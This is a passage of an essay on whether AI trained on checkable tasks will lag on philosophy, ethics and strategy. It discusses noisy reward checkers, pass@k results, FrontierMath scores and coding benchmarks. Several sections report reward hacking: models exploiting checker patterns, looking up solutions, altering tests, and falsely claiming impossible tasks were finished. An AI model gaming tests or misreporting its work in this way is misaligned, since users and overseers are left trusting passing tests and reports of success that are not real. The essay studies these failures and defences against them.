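Experiments support the theory broadly, but not in every detail. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python code, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as they had predicted. Their theory also implies that a noisy checker only delays learning, so the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would have with a perfect checker. In practice, though, developers stop training at some point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random errors also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed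 length or a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Errors in the rewards often cause only small losses. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But a different model's performance collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Training tends to suffer more when the checker passes wrong answers than when it fails right ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that a small model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. The average fell to 47.8% when the checker was set to fail 10% of right answers, and to 46.8% when it was set to pass 10% of wrong ones.

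All this holds for random errors, but a checker's mistakes are much more harmful when they follow a pattern the model can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker also passed wrong answers with a particular feature. When that feature was the word "python", the model learned to produce the word instead of the right answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the checker accepted the trick only half the time, the model didn't learn it, because it brought too little reward compared with the model's other answers.

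A checker's error rate at the start of training can therefore be misleading. Suppose the 1% of wrong answers that the good checker passes all share one trick. Each time the model uses the trick, it earns a reward and becomes more likely to use it again. Soon most answers use it, and a checker that was 99% reliable on the model's early answers is wrong about nearly all its later ones. The poor checker would train the model better, because its errors are random.

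Premise 1 needs amending to account for this. How well a model learns depends less on how often the checker errs than on whether the model can find an error and repeatedly exploit it. Wei's "low noise" covers only how often the checker errs. The evidence is narrow, though. Gupta and Joshi note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

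In practice, checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. A program that compares answers character by character may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". According to an audit in the survey, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically equivalent to the correct one. Unit tests more often make the opposite mistake of passing wrong programs.

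### New ability, or better use of old ability?

GRPO can only strengthen answers that the model already produces, so training on checked answers may make a model more consistent at what it learned in pretraining without making it more capable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many tries at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any try succeeded.

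A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Giving a model many tries therefore tests whether it can solve a problem at all, while giving it one tests how reliably it does so. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after training on checked answers in mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the untrained models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, the untrained version of a 32-billion-weight model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems in 128 tries than the trained version did.

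Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The untrained model had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 such problems in one set. They concluded that training had made the model better at choosing good lines of reasoning it already had, but that it had also lost some others. Copying a stronger model's reasoning did extend what a model could solve. Later experiments on two small models, described in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), showed the same pattern, and in the tests in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), models lost success on more questions than they gained it on.

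Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which one model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose by 21.4 points after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have drawn out something the model already had. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark in pretraining, since it could fill in the rest of more than half of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Two other families of models improved little or got worse.

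Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that counting success over many tries is a biased test of this kind of training. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is almost certain to solve it within 256. Further training on that problem can't raise the many-tries score, but it can lower the score on other problems by narrowing the range of answers the model tries. When they trained a model for 20 passes through the data, its single-try score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% after the fifth pass, while its 256-try score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 tries still became solvable during training, so a falling overall score can hide real gains.

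They then trained only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed, and the 256-try score rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no signal from those problems, because it compares each answer with the others in its group and all of them were wrong. A method without that comparison can still penalise failure, and Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1 instead of 0.

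Other researchers have obtained larger gains by helping the model with problems at or beyond the limit of its ability. Cai and colleagues found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 tries, showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds of this, the model's 256-try score was on average 9.8 points above the original model's, whereas ordinary training had left it 0.5 points below. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) took a family of puzzles that a model had never fully solved in 128 tries and trained it in stages until it solved all of them.

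The two sides may be closer than they look. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a theory of how training on simple steps can build complex skills. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 60% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 0.6% of the time. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it will solve the problem about 60% of the time. The model could already do every step some of the time, so whether to call this a new ability is partly a matter of definition. A review of the field, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the debate as unresolved.

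Both sides agree that such training makes a model more reliable on a single try. This matters a lot because in ordinary use someone has to pick out the good answer, and a model that solves a problem once in 256 tries is useful only to a person who can check its answers. If the sceptics are right, a model that does badly at unchecked tasks would often be able to produce good answers, but not reliably. That would still support the argument that philosophy will be automated more slowly, since nobody can easily pick out the good essays from 256 on ethics.

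### The record in mathematics

The best-known measure of progress in hard mathematics is FrontierMath, a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level problems that can take specialists weeks. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, a record at the time, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a score of 38% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, had scored 97.6%.

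The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. Some early scores may have been too low because the checker was wrong. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI regraded past answers to one problem after finding a fault in its grader. These corrections can't account for a rise from 5% to nearly 100%, but they show how hard it is to write a reliable answer key for mathematics at this level, even when experts vet it.

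OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro's results suggested that this access gave it no unfair advantage. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, though the difference was not statistically significant on so few problems.

Unsolved mathematical problems are a stronger test. They have no answer key, but a proof assistant such as Lean can check the model's proof. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra resolved or made substantial progress on decades-old open problems in fields including geometry, group theory and cryptography. Since nobody had published the answers, the model can't have copied them. Testing whether Astra could have found them before reinforcement learning, given enough tries, would require the version from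 before that training.

A list of successes doesn't show how often the model failed. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. Thezvi adds that the Lean proofs don't guarantee that all ten results prove what OpenAI says they do, because the formal statements may not match the original problems, a common source of trouble. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that reported 4,833 findings in five formal-proof benchmarks, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

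*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, measures failures as well as successes. It uses 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, working alone on a budget of $300. Astra solved two (3%).

A model can solve nearly all of one set of checkable problems and 3% of another, so being checkable doesn't make a problem easy. At most, it makes progress on the problem faster. The Erdős problems are also graded without partial credit, so when every attempt fails, the feedback doesn't show which one came closest.

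The rise in FrontierMath scores fits premise 1. But between 2025 and 2026 companies also built larger models and gave them more time to think, and we can't tell from mathematics results alone how much of the rise came from good checkers.

### What tests miss in code

Software tests are a much weaker check than a proof assistant, though programming looked ideal for training on checked answers because programmers already write tests. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests for a popular set of programming exercises 80-fold, models' measured success rates fell by up to 19% to 29%. Another study in their survey examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an AI system must fix real faults in open-source software and the project's tests decide whether it has succeeded. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled, a program that kept trying could find a wrong fix that passed the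 tests.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training on such tests in detail. The team, which builds the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, turned corrections from the code-sharing site GitHub into training tasks. It kept a task only if its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. Some tests still had little to do with the instructions, and some required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake in the original. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private conversations that the model couldn't see. Tasks that the model never solved had far more of these defects than tasks it often solved, so a developer who took the unsolved tasks for hard problems would have wasted effort on broken ones.

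Models also found ways to pass tests without doing the work. They searched the internet for the published correction, found it in the project's history or altered the tests. The team had already removed later corrections from the project histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it, and most of the known shortcuts no longer raised the model's chance of passing. The exception was looking up a ready-made solution, which occurred in 4.3% of attempts. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

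The researchers then trained the model with a monitor that read through each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. They compared it with the same model trained without the monitor, on three benchmarks:

| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, with no sign of a shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with signs of a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
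| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The third row is the sum of the first two and shows the score based on the tests alone. The model trained without a monitor scored higher on this measure, although more than 40% of its passes involved a shortcut. The improvement with the monitor may be somewhat overstated, because the team used the same kind of monitor to train the model and to count shortcuts, and a model could learn tricks that the monitor misses. The team tried to limit this by reviewing new attempts during training and adding new tricks to the list.

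Impossible or broken tasks are particularly dangerous because, under the formula for advantage, they can teach only cheating. If no honest answer can pass, the model learns nothing from eight honest attempts. If one of the eight cheats and passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. In experiments, Gupta and Joshi likewise found that when a model can alter its own checker, it learns to cheat most readily if honest rewards are scarce.

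Bowkis and colleagues cite AI companies' own reports that finished models cheat on coding tasks that can't be completed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The rates measure different behaviour, so they aren't comparable, and impossible tasks are extreme by design. But when a model cheats or makes a false claim, a user who doesn't know the task is impossible will see only a passing test or a report of success.

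Developers can strengthen tests once they know how systems might exploit them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding systems build on their own earlier work, treats the system's code as if an attacker had written it. Its checker rebuilds each program from source and runs it from an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score. One task is to calculate the layout of a web page. Most elements have the same value for one property, so a program that always printed that value would usually get that property right. The checker therefore gives credit for an element only if all its values are correct. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, hardening the graders cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the rate of honest successes.

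But each precaution takes human effort, and a stronger model may find a gap that the last one missed. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checkers. This weakens the claim that tests take little effort because people write them once and reuse them a million times.

Better tests also can't help with requirements that nobody has written down. The team argues that people often can't spell out everything they want from a program until they see one that lacks it. For example, a person can check Wei's website at a glance, but a training program can't, because code that runs without errors may still produce an ugly page or a menu that doesn't open. When the team broke 671 web-design tasks into checklists, only 38% of the items concerned whether the page worked correctly. The rest covered things like content, layout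 and appearance. The team used AI models to judge these, and such judges have weaknesses.

The team also studied conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant, using an AI model to label each of the engineers' replies as positive, negative or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Faulty execution caused 57% of the complaints, and good tests might have caught those faults. Another 21% arose because the assistant misunderstood the request. A test catches such a misunderstanding only if its author understood the request better than the assistant did, and an assistant that writes its own tests will build the same misunderstanding into them.

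The team calls building a faithful checker an open problem for long projects, in which a system writes a large program from a general description. The description leaves most decisions to the system, so no set of tests prepared in advance can cover all the acceptable results.

Engineering therefore includes tasks on both sides of the division in premise 2. Models have improved quickly at writing functions that pass a thorough set of tests, which is a checkable task. Working out what the customer needs and judging whether a large system meets that need are much harder to check. If the argument is right, AI should lag there too, and fast-rising coding scores will overstate how much of an engineer's job AI can do.

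## Why philosophy, ethics and strategy are hard to check

Parts of engineering are hard to check too, but according to premise 2, most work in philosophy, ethics and strategy is. The reasons differ by field. A strategy has an observable outcome, but it comes late, happens once and depends partly on luck. A philosophical theory seldom has an observable outcome. In ethics, people also disagree about what would make an answer right.

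### Questions without a method

Dai sees philosophy as what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established method for answering it. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* he calls it slow but general. It may be able to make progress on any kind of problem, but some philosophical problems still have no final answers after thousands of years of work. People got further when they used philosophy to look for faster methods. Once they worked out how to test hypotheses, for example, they no longer had to settle each question about nature by argument.

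The slowness would matter less if people could tell when they had finished. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical computer that can revise its output any number of times, and that counts as having solved a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last answer is correct. Someone watching this computer can never be sure that the current answer is the last one. Similarly, philosophers may already have the right theory of free will, but a new counterargument could appear tomorrow. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of debate would settle every philosophical problem.

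Dai also describes philosophy as a way of extending judgement to unfamiliar cases. Machine-learning systems often make confident mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, but people sometimes notice that a case is strange, feel confused and start to reason about it. Dai's examples include whether we should have moral concern for insects or reinforcement-learning programs.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, develops this second description in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He describes philosophers proposing a general account of a concept such as knowledge or right action, testing it on unusual cases, and then revising either the account or their verdicts on the cases until the two fit together. He calls philosophy "human-like" if people would endorse it on reflection, and avoids the word "correct" because some questions may have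 no objectively correct answer. For example, there may be several reasonable ways to extend people's existing moral ideas to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care a great deal that an AI does it their way, without being able to explain what their way is. Teaching an AI to do this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

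Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of human-like philosophy eventually. He worries more about whether it would actually reason that way when it could reason differently. But he adds that when AI gains this ability could matter too, since people will rely on earlier systems for important work.

He also explains why philosophy may be harder to check than other subjects that lack quick experiments. A forecast about AI in 2027 is hard to evaluate in 2025 only because the evidence isn't available yet, so researchers can practise on shorter forecasts or old ones whose results they know. In philosophy, and especially in ethics, that evidence never becomes available. People can observe which views philosophers come to agree on, but those views could still be wrong.

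Evidence can sometimes count against a philosophical claim. Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that we know, without needing to look, that space obeys Euclid's geometry. In 1919 astronomers measured starlight bending as it passed the sun, as Einstein had predicted from a theory in which matter curves space and time. Many philosophers concluded that Kant had been wrong. But the evidence took 138 years to arrive, and some of Kant's defenders replied that he was only describing how space must appear to us.

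### How far philosophers disagree

If philosophers had a reliable way to check their answers, we would expect their views to converge. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers 100 questions to see how far their views had converged. About 1,800 replied. The table shows the shares who accepted or leaned towards the leading answers to five of the questions.

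| Question | Leading answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a god? | No: 67% | Yes: 19% |
| Are there moral facts? | Yes: 62% | No: 26% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes: 52% | No: 32% |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes: 39% | Take one box: 31% |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics: 37% | Deontology: 32%; consequentialism: 31% |

Newcomb's problem shows why calculation doesn't settle these disputes. A very accurate predictor lets you take either a closed box or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, while those who take both receive $11,000. Anybody can confirm these figures by simulating the game. Philosophers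 who would take both boxes accept the figures, but reply that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both always leaves you $1,000 richer than taking only the closed box. The dispute is about what makes a choice rational, which the simulation doesn't test.

The survey probably makes philosophers look more divided than they are. Bourget and Chalmers asked about questions that philosophers still debate, and fewer than a quarter of those invited responded. Respondents largely agreed on some questions. About 80% accepted that a world exists outside our minds and that we can know about it, though no experiment produced that agreement either.

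Chalmers had drawn on an earlier version of the survey in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). He argued that philosophers have made many kinds of progress, such as sharper distinctions and better arguments, but have converged on the truth about the big questions much less than scientists have in their fields. An argument for a strong conclusion usually has a premise that opponents can deny, so both sides tend to end up with a clearer view of where they disagree.

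Disagreement alone doesn't prove that a subject lacks ways to check its answers. Philosophers might disagree because their field is small, or because they grow attached to their theories. Mathematicians also grow attached to their conjectures, but they give them up when somebody produces a counterexample.

### What would make a moral claim right

If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, a moral claim is right when it matches them, but nobody can look them up to check. A physicist can check a claim about electrons with a detector, but most philosophers who believe in moral facts don't expect them to have effects that an instrument could detect. They rely instead on intuitions about particular cases, much as a scientist relies on observations.

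Intuitions are an unreliable check, partly because whole societies can share the same mistakes. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and a machine trained on the moral verdicts of educated Greeks would probably have learned to give the same answer. Physicists could test for the aether, but no measurement could have refuted someone who defended slavery. People rejected slavery after centuries of argument, testimony, revolt and war.

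Intuitions also change with details that shouldn't matter. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. A model trained on such judgements would partly learn the effects of question order.

On another view, a moral claim is right if people would endorse it after ideal reflection, with all the relevant facts and as much time as they needed. That makes the claim a prediction about people, which sounds easier to check. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog says in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought, that what we would care about under such conditions is verifiable.

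A philosophical answer may be verifiable in principle through ideal reflection, but nobody can carry out that reflection. Researchers could approximate it by asking 200 volunteers to study the ethics of eating meat for a month, with half reading the arguments in favour first and half reading the arguments against first. If both halves reached the same conclusion, that would be some evidence of where reflection leads, though grading this one answer would have taken 200 people a month. If they disagreed, the researchers would have to decide which order was closer to ideal, which is partly a philosophical question. Carlsmith adds that different people may reach different values through reflection, so somebody must also choose whose reflection counts.

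Philosophers disagree about which of these standards applies, as the survey figures on moral facts show. A developer would therefore have to take a side before building a general checker for ethics.

Some ethical questions are easy to check. Almost everybody agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, and readers can usually agree on whether an assistant has lied about what it did. Carlsmith similarly argues that nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to condemn an AI that tries to kill people or escape human control. Developers can build fairly good checks for such cases, but not for cases that are new or that people disagree about. Those are also the cases where people would most want a better moral reasoner than themselves.

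### One outcome and a lot of luck

In October 1962 President Kennedy had to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several advisers urged air strikes, possibly followed by an invasion. He chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. That good result doesn't settle whether the blockade was a good choice. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, so he may have been reckless and lucky, or he may have chosen the least reckless option available.

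Some of the feedback on the advice President Kennedy received during the Cuban missile crisis took thirty years to arrive. In 1992 a Soviet general disclosed that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons they could have used against an invasion. This was strong evidence against the advice to invade. But nobody will ever learn what air strikes alone would have led to.

A single outcome would be weak evidence of a strategist's skill even if it were known immediately. Suppose good strategists succeed in 70% of their decisions and poor ones in 40%, and that an adviser is equally likely to be either. If the adviser's first plan succeeds, the probability that they are good rises from 50% to only 64%. Seven successes in ten similar decisions would raise it to 86%, but few governments make that many similar decisions about nuclear war.

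Some strategists get far more practice. An investor may make hundreds of trades a year, and an online shop can test two prices on different customers in the same afternoon. So premise 2 is weakest for repeated decisions with measurable goals and strongest for rare decisions about whole societies.

Simulation narrows this gap only a little. In a war game, players can face the same crisis a hundred times, but a referee or a program has to decide how the enemy reacts. A model that practises on the game will learn to beat the enemy the game's designers imagined, who may behave differently from a real one.

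### The checks philosophers do have

Philosophers can often show that an argument is bad, even when they can't show that its conclusion is true. The simplest check is for validity, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises. If someone writes the argument in a formal language, a proof assistant can check this in moments. A computer can also search for a contradiction among a set of principles, or for an imaginary situation in which they are all true. Finding such a situation proves that the principles are consistent.

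These programs have found mistakes that experts missed. The logician Kurt Gödel left notes containing a formal argument that God exists. Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported that an automatic theorem prover had found a contradiction in the assumptions of his original version. A slightly different version by the logician Dana Scott is consistent.

AI now helps with work on Gödel's argument for God's existence. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) checks each of its theorems in two proof assistants, Isabelle and Lean, and the Lean version was developed in continuous interaction with Anthropic's Claude. An atheist can accept all of these checks and still reject one of the argument's assumptions.

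Voting theory, which shares many methods with formal ethics, shows why such checks are useful. *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover* (2021) lists several published claims that counterexamples disproved. One is the economist Kenneth Arrow's original statement of his theorem that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* identifies cases missing from versions of a published proof of the same theorem.

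Counterexamples work outside formal logic too. For a long time many philosophers defined knowledge as a true belief held for good reason. Suppose a man glances at a stopped clock that reads three, and it happens to be three. He has a true belief and a good reason for it, but most people wouldn't say that he knows the time. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper with two cases of this kind, and the definition lost most of its support. Checking a definition this way is quick, but it depends on an intuition about the case, and a philosopher who doesn't share the intuition can keep the definition.

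The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that philosophers could use checks like these much more. According to *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), a talk on his methods, he recommends that they prefer precision to profundity, build formal models whose predictions they can test, and accept constraints from other subjects. This advice rests on his view, summarised in *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, that philosophy is a science much like the others, although, like mathematics, it is not a natural science. If he is right, methods that automate other sciences might work on philosophy too.

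A grader could use Williamson's recommendations to mark essays for rigour, but an essay with full marks could still start from a false premise.

### Five principles that cannot all be true

Population ethics shows how far formal checks can go. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some natural ways of comparing populations lead to what he called the repugnant conclusion. It holds that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view, which ranks populations by adding up everyone's wellbeing, implies this. Ten billion people with a wellbeing of 100 have a total of 1 trillion, but two trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 have a total of 2 trillion.

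Many people would simply reject the total view. But Parfit showed that a few modest judgements lead in the same direction. Compare three populations:

- **A** contains ten billion people at 100.
- **A+** contains the same ten billion at 100 and another ten billion at 50.
- **B** contains twenty billion people at 80.

A seems better than B, since otherwise the same reasoning, repeated many times, would lead to the repugnant conclusion. A+ seems at least as good as A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has the same number of people, a higher average (80 instead of 75) and no inequality. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B should be better than A.

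In *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023), Xavier Parent and Christoph Benzmüller gave these three judgements to the proof assistant Isabelle. It proved that they contradict each other if "at least as good as" is transitive, meaning that whenever X equals or beats Y and Y equals or beats Z, X also equals or beats Z. When Parent and Benzmüller dropped transitivity, as the philosopher Larry Temkin and others have proposed, the program found a small model in which all three judgements hold. The judgements can also all hold under a weaker rule that only forbids cycles in which each option is strictly better than the one before, for example if A+ is exactly as good as A.

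For another weakened rule, the result depended on the definition of "best". If the best option is one that is at least as good as every alternative, the judgements were consistent. If it is any option that no alternative beats, they were inconsistent, at least in finite models. Isabelle can't be used to check which definition matches what people mean by "best". Parent and Benzmüller (2024) published their files in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, so anyone can rerun the tests.

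The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of stronger theorems from principles that are harder to reject. His sixth uses five, which in rough terms are:

- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority:** a slight loss to one person can be worth it if enough other people go from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
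- **Non-Elitism:** a slight loss to one better-off person can be worth it if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- **Weak Non-Sadism:** for some number of people with bad lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of people whose lives are worth living.
- **Weak Quality Addition:** for some number of terrible lives, adding them along with any number of lives barely worth living is no better than adding enough excellent lives instead.

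Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. His proof is a finite series of steps, so a proof assistant could check it, as Isabelle checked that Parfit's three judgements conflict.

It would also make the assumptions explicit. The philosophers Teruji Thomas and Erik Carlson pointed out that Arrhenius's theorems rely on a further assumption, that a finite number of slight steps can lead from any level of wellbeing to any other. In Roger Crisp's example, an oyster feels mild pleasure, and each extra day makes its life slightly better. Many people think that no number of days would make its life as good as the composer Joseph Haydn's, which casts doubt on the assumption. Without it, a ranking that puts some goods above any quantity of others satisfies all five principles. Philosophers have since repaired the theorems by replacing slight losses with slightly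 higher risks of loss, so rejecting the assumption no longer avoids them for choices with uncertain results.

This is progress, but the theorem gives no reason to drop one principle instead of another. The total view keeps the first four principles and drops Weak Quality Addition. The average view, which ranks populations by their average wellbeing, drops Weak Non-Sadism instead. If 1,000 people have a wellbeing of 100, adding one person at −10, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to about 99.9. Adding 1,000 people at 10 instead, whose lives are worth living, lowers it to 55. On the average view, adding the person with the bad life is therefore better, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion.

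Later work has not settled the choice. Spears and Budolfson's *Repugnant conclusions* argues that every ranking under consideration in population economics implies some form of the repugnant conclusion. If so, that conclusion can't be a reason to prefer one ranking to another. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) shows that a ranking can avoid both conclusions, but that the impossibility returns if the two requirements are made slightly stronger.

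Such theorems narrow the options slowly. A philosopher who might accept any combination of ten principles has 1,024 combinations to consider. A proof that a particular five conflict eliminates only the 32 that contain all five. A machine could prove thousands of theorems like this, but people would still have to choose among the consistent combinations and judge which principles were worth testing.

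### Do questions leave philosophy once people can check them?

Philosophy may look uncheckable only because of how people use the word. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis points out that physics began as natural philosophy, economics grew out of moral philosophy and psychology grew out of the philosophy of mind. Once people find clear definitions and a method for a group of questions, they stop calling them philosophy, so the questions still called philosophy will always be the ones that lack these, however good philosophers are. Ruthenis believes that the main obstacle to automating philosophy is the lack of clear definitions, and proposes some.

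Questions do sometimes become checkable in this way. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others asked what it means to follow a mechanical procedure, which sounds like a philosophical question. Their definitions were quite different but turned out to cover exactly the same procedures. That agreement persuaded most people that the definitions were right, and mathematicians have been proving theorems about computation ever since.

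But a developer can only train a model with the checkers available at the time. The hard part of Turing's work was finding the definition, and no program in 1935 could have graded his attempts. The agreement between the definitions was a kind of check, but it came only after several people had found them independently. If AI learns to find such definitions, the amount of uncheckable philosophy may shrink quickly, but it would have to learn this without a good checker.

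A new science may also take over only part of the question. Psychologists can measure how many people think it is wrong to eat meat, but not whether those people are right. Chalmers accepted that philosophy appears to lack progress partly because successful fields have left it, but many of its biggest questions have stayed.

### Knowledge that nobody can verify

Bentham's Bulldog objects that people know many things they can't verify. For example, we know that the universe is billions of years old, although no observation could rule out that it appeared five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction, not philosophy, yet people ended up with some philosophical ability, so developers who aim directly at that ability ought to do better.

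This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an unchecked skill must be absent. But that isn't Premise 2, and the argument requires only slower progress in philosophy than in code. The examples are also unusually easy, since almost nobody seriously believes the universe is five minutes old.

Bentham's Bulldog offers a harder example, a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, making her forget the first waking. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer is one third, while other philosophers are just as sure it is one half. At least one side is wrong, and a model learning from both would need some way to tell which.

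Evolution is a doubtful guide too. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that natural selection would have favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive, such as the belief that we owe more to our own children, whether or not they were true. A more hopeful possibility is that people acquired a general ability to reason for practical purposes and could then apply it to philosophy. That would be a case of transfer, so its relevance to AI depends on premise 3.

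### A subject without a laboratory

Philosophy needs almost no equipment, so AI might speed it up more than subjects that depend on experiments. Bentham's Bulldog expects contact with the physical world to become a bottleneck once very large numbers of capable AI systems exist. If machines could think a thousand times faster than people, they could do ten years of philosophical thinking in about four days, but a five-year medical trial would still take five years.

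This objection does limit the argument to engineering that a computer can check. Philosophy needs no laboratory, so it might well advance faster than bridge building or medicine. But mathematics needs no laboratory either, and it has proof assistants. Abundant AI reasoning would speed up both subjects, but a machine could reliably discard its own mistakes only in mathematics.

History also counts against the objection. Physicists have reached far more agreement than philosophers over the past four centuries, even though physicists often have to wait for experiments and philosophers never have. Experiments take time, but they show which ideas are wrong. Without them, more thinking may only make each position more consistent with its own starting point. Bentham's Bulldog recognises this danger and allows that an ideal Kantian might be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than an ideal utilitarian.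 The blogger estimates about a 60% chance that the world could, even in principle, build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

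## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

Even if nobody can build a good checker for philosophy, a model might learn to do philosophy by practising on subjects that have one. Premise 3 is that this will only partly work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects it to work almost completely.

### Amodei's expectation

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said he expected AI to handle coding from end to end within one or two years. He put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. He attributed about half of his remaining doubt to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and the other half to tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as fundamental as the gene-editing tool CRISPR,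 or writing a novel. He called this second half his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" but said he was almost certain that there was a reliable path to such tasks.

Patel objected that anyone who puts so much weight on verification must doubt that models generalize, since people get better at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei denied this, saying "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't," but he gave no example. If he was wrong, he expected AI to do all the verifiable tasks and many, but not all, of the others.

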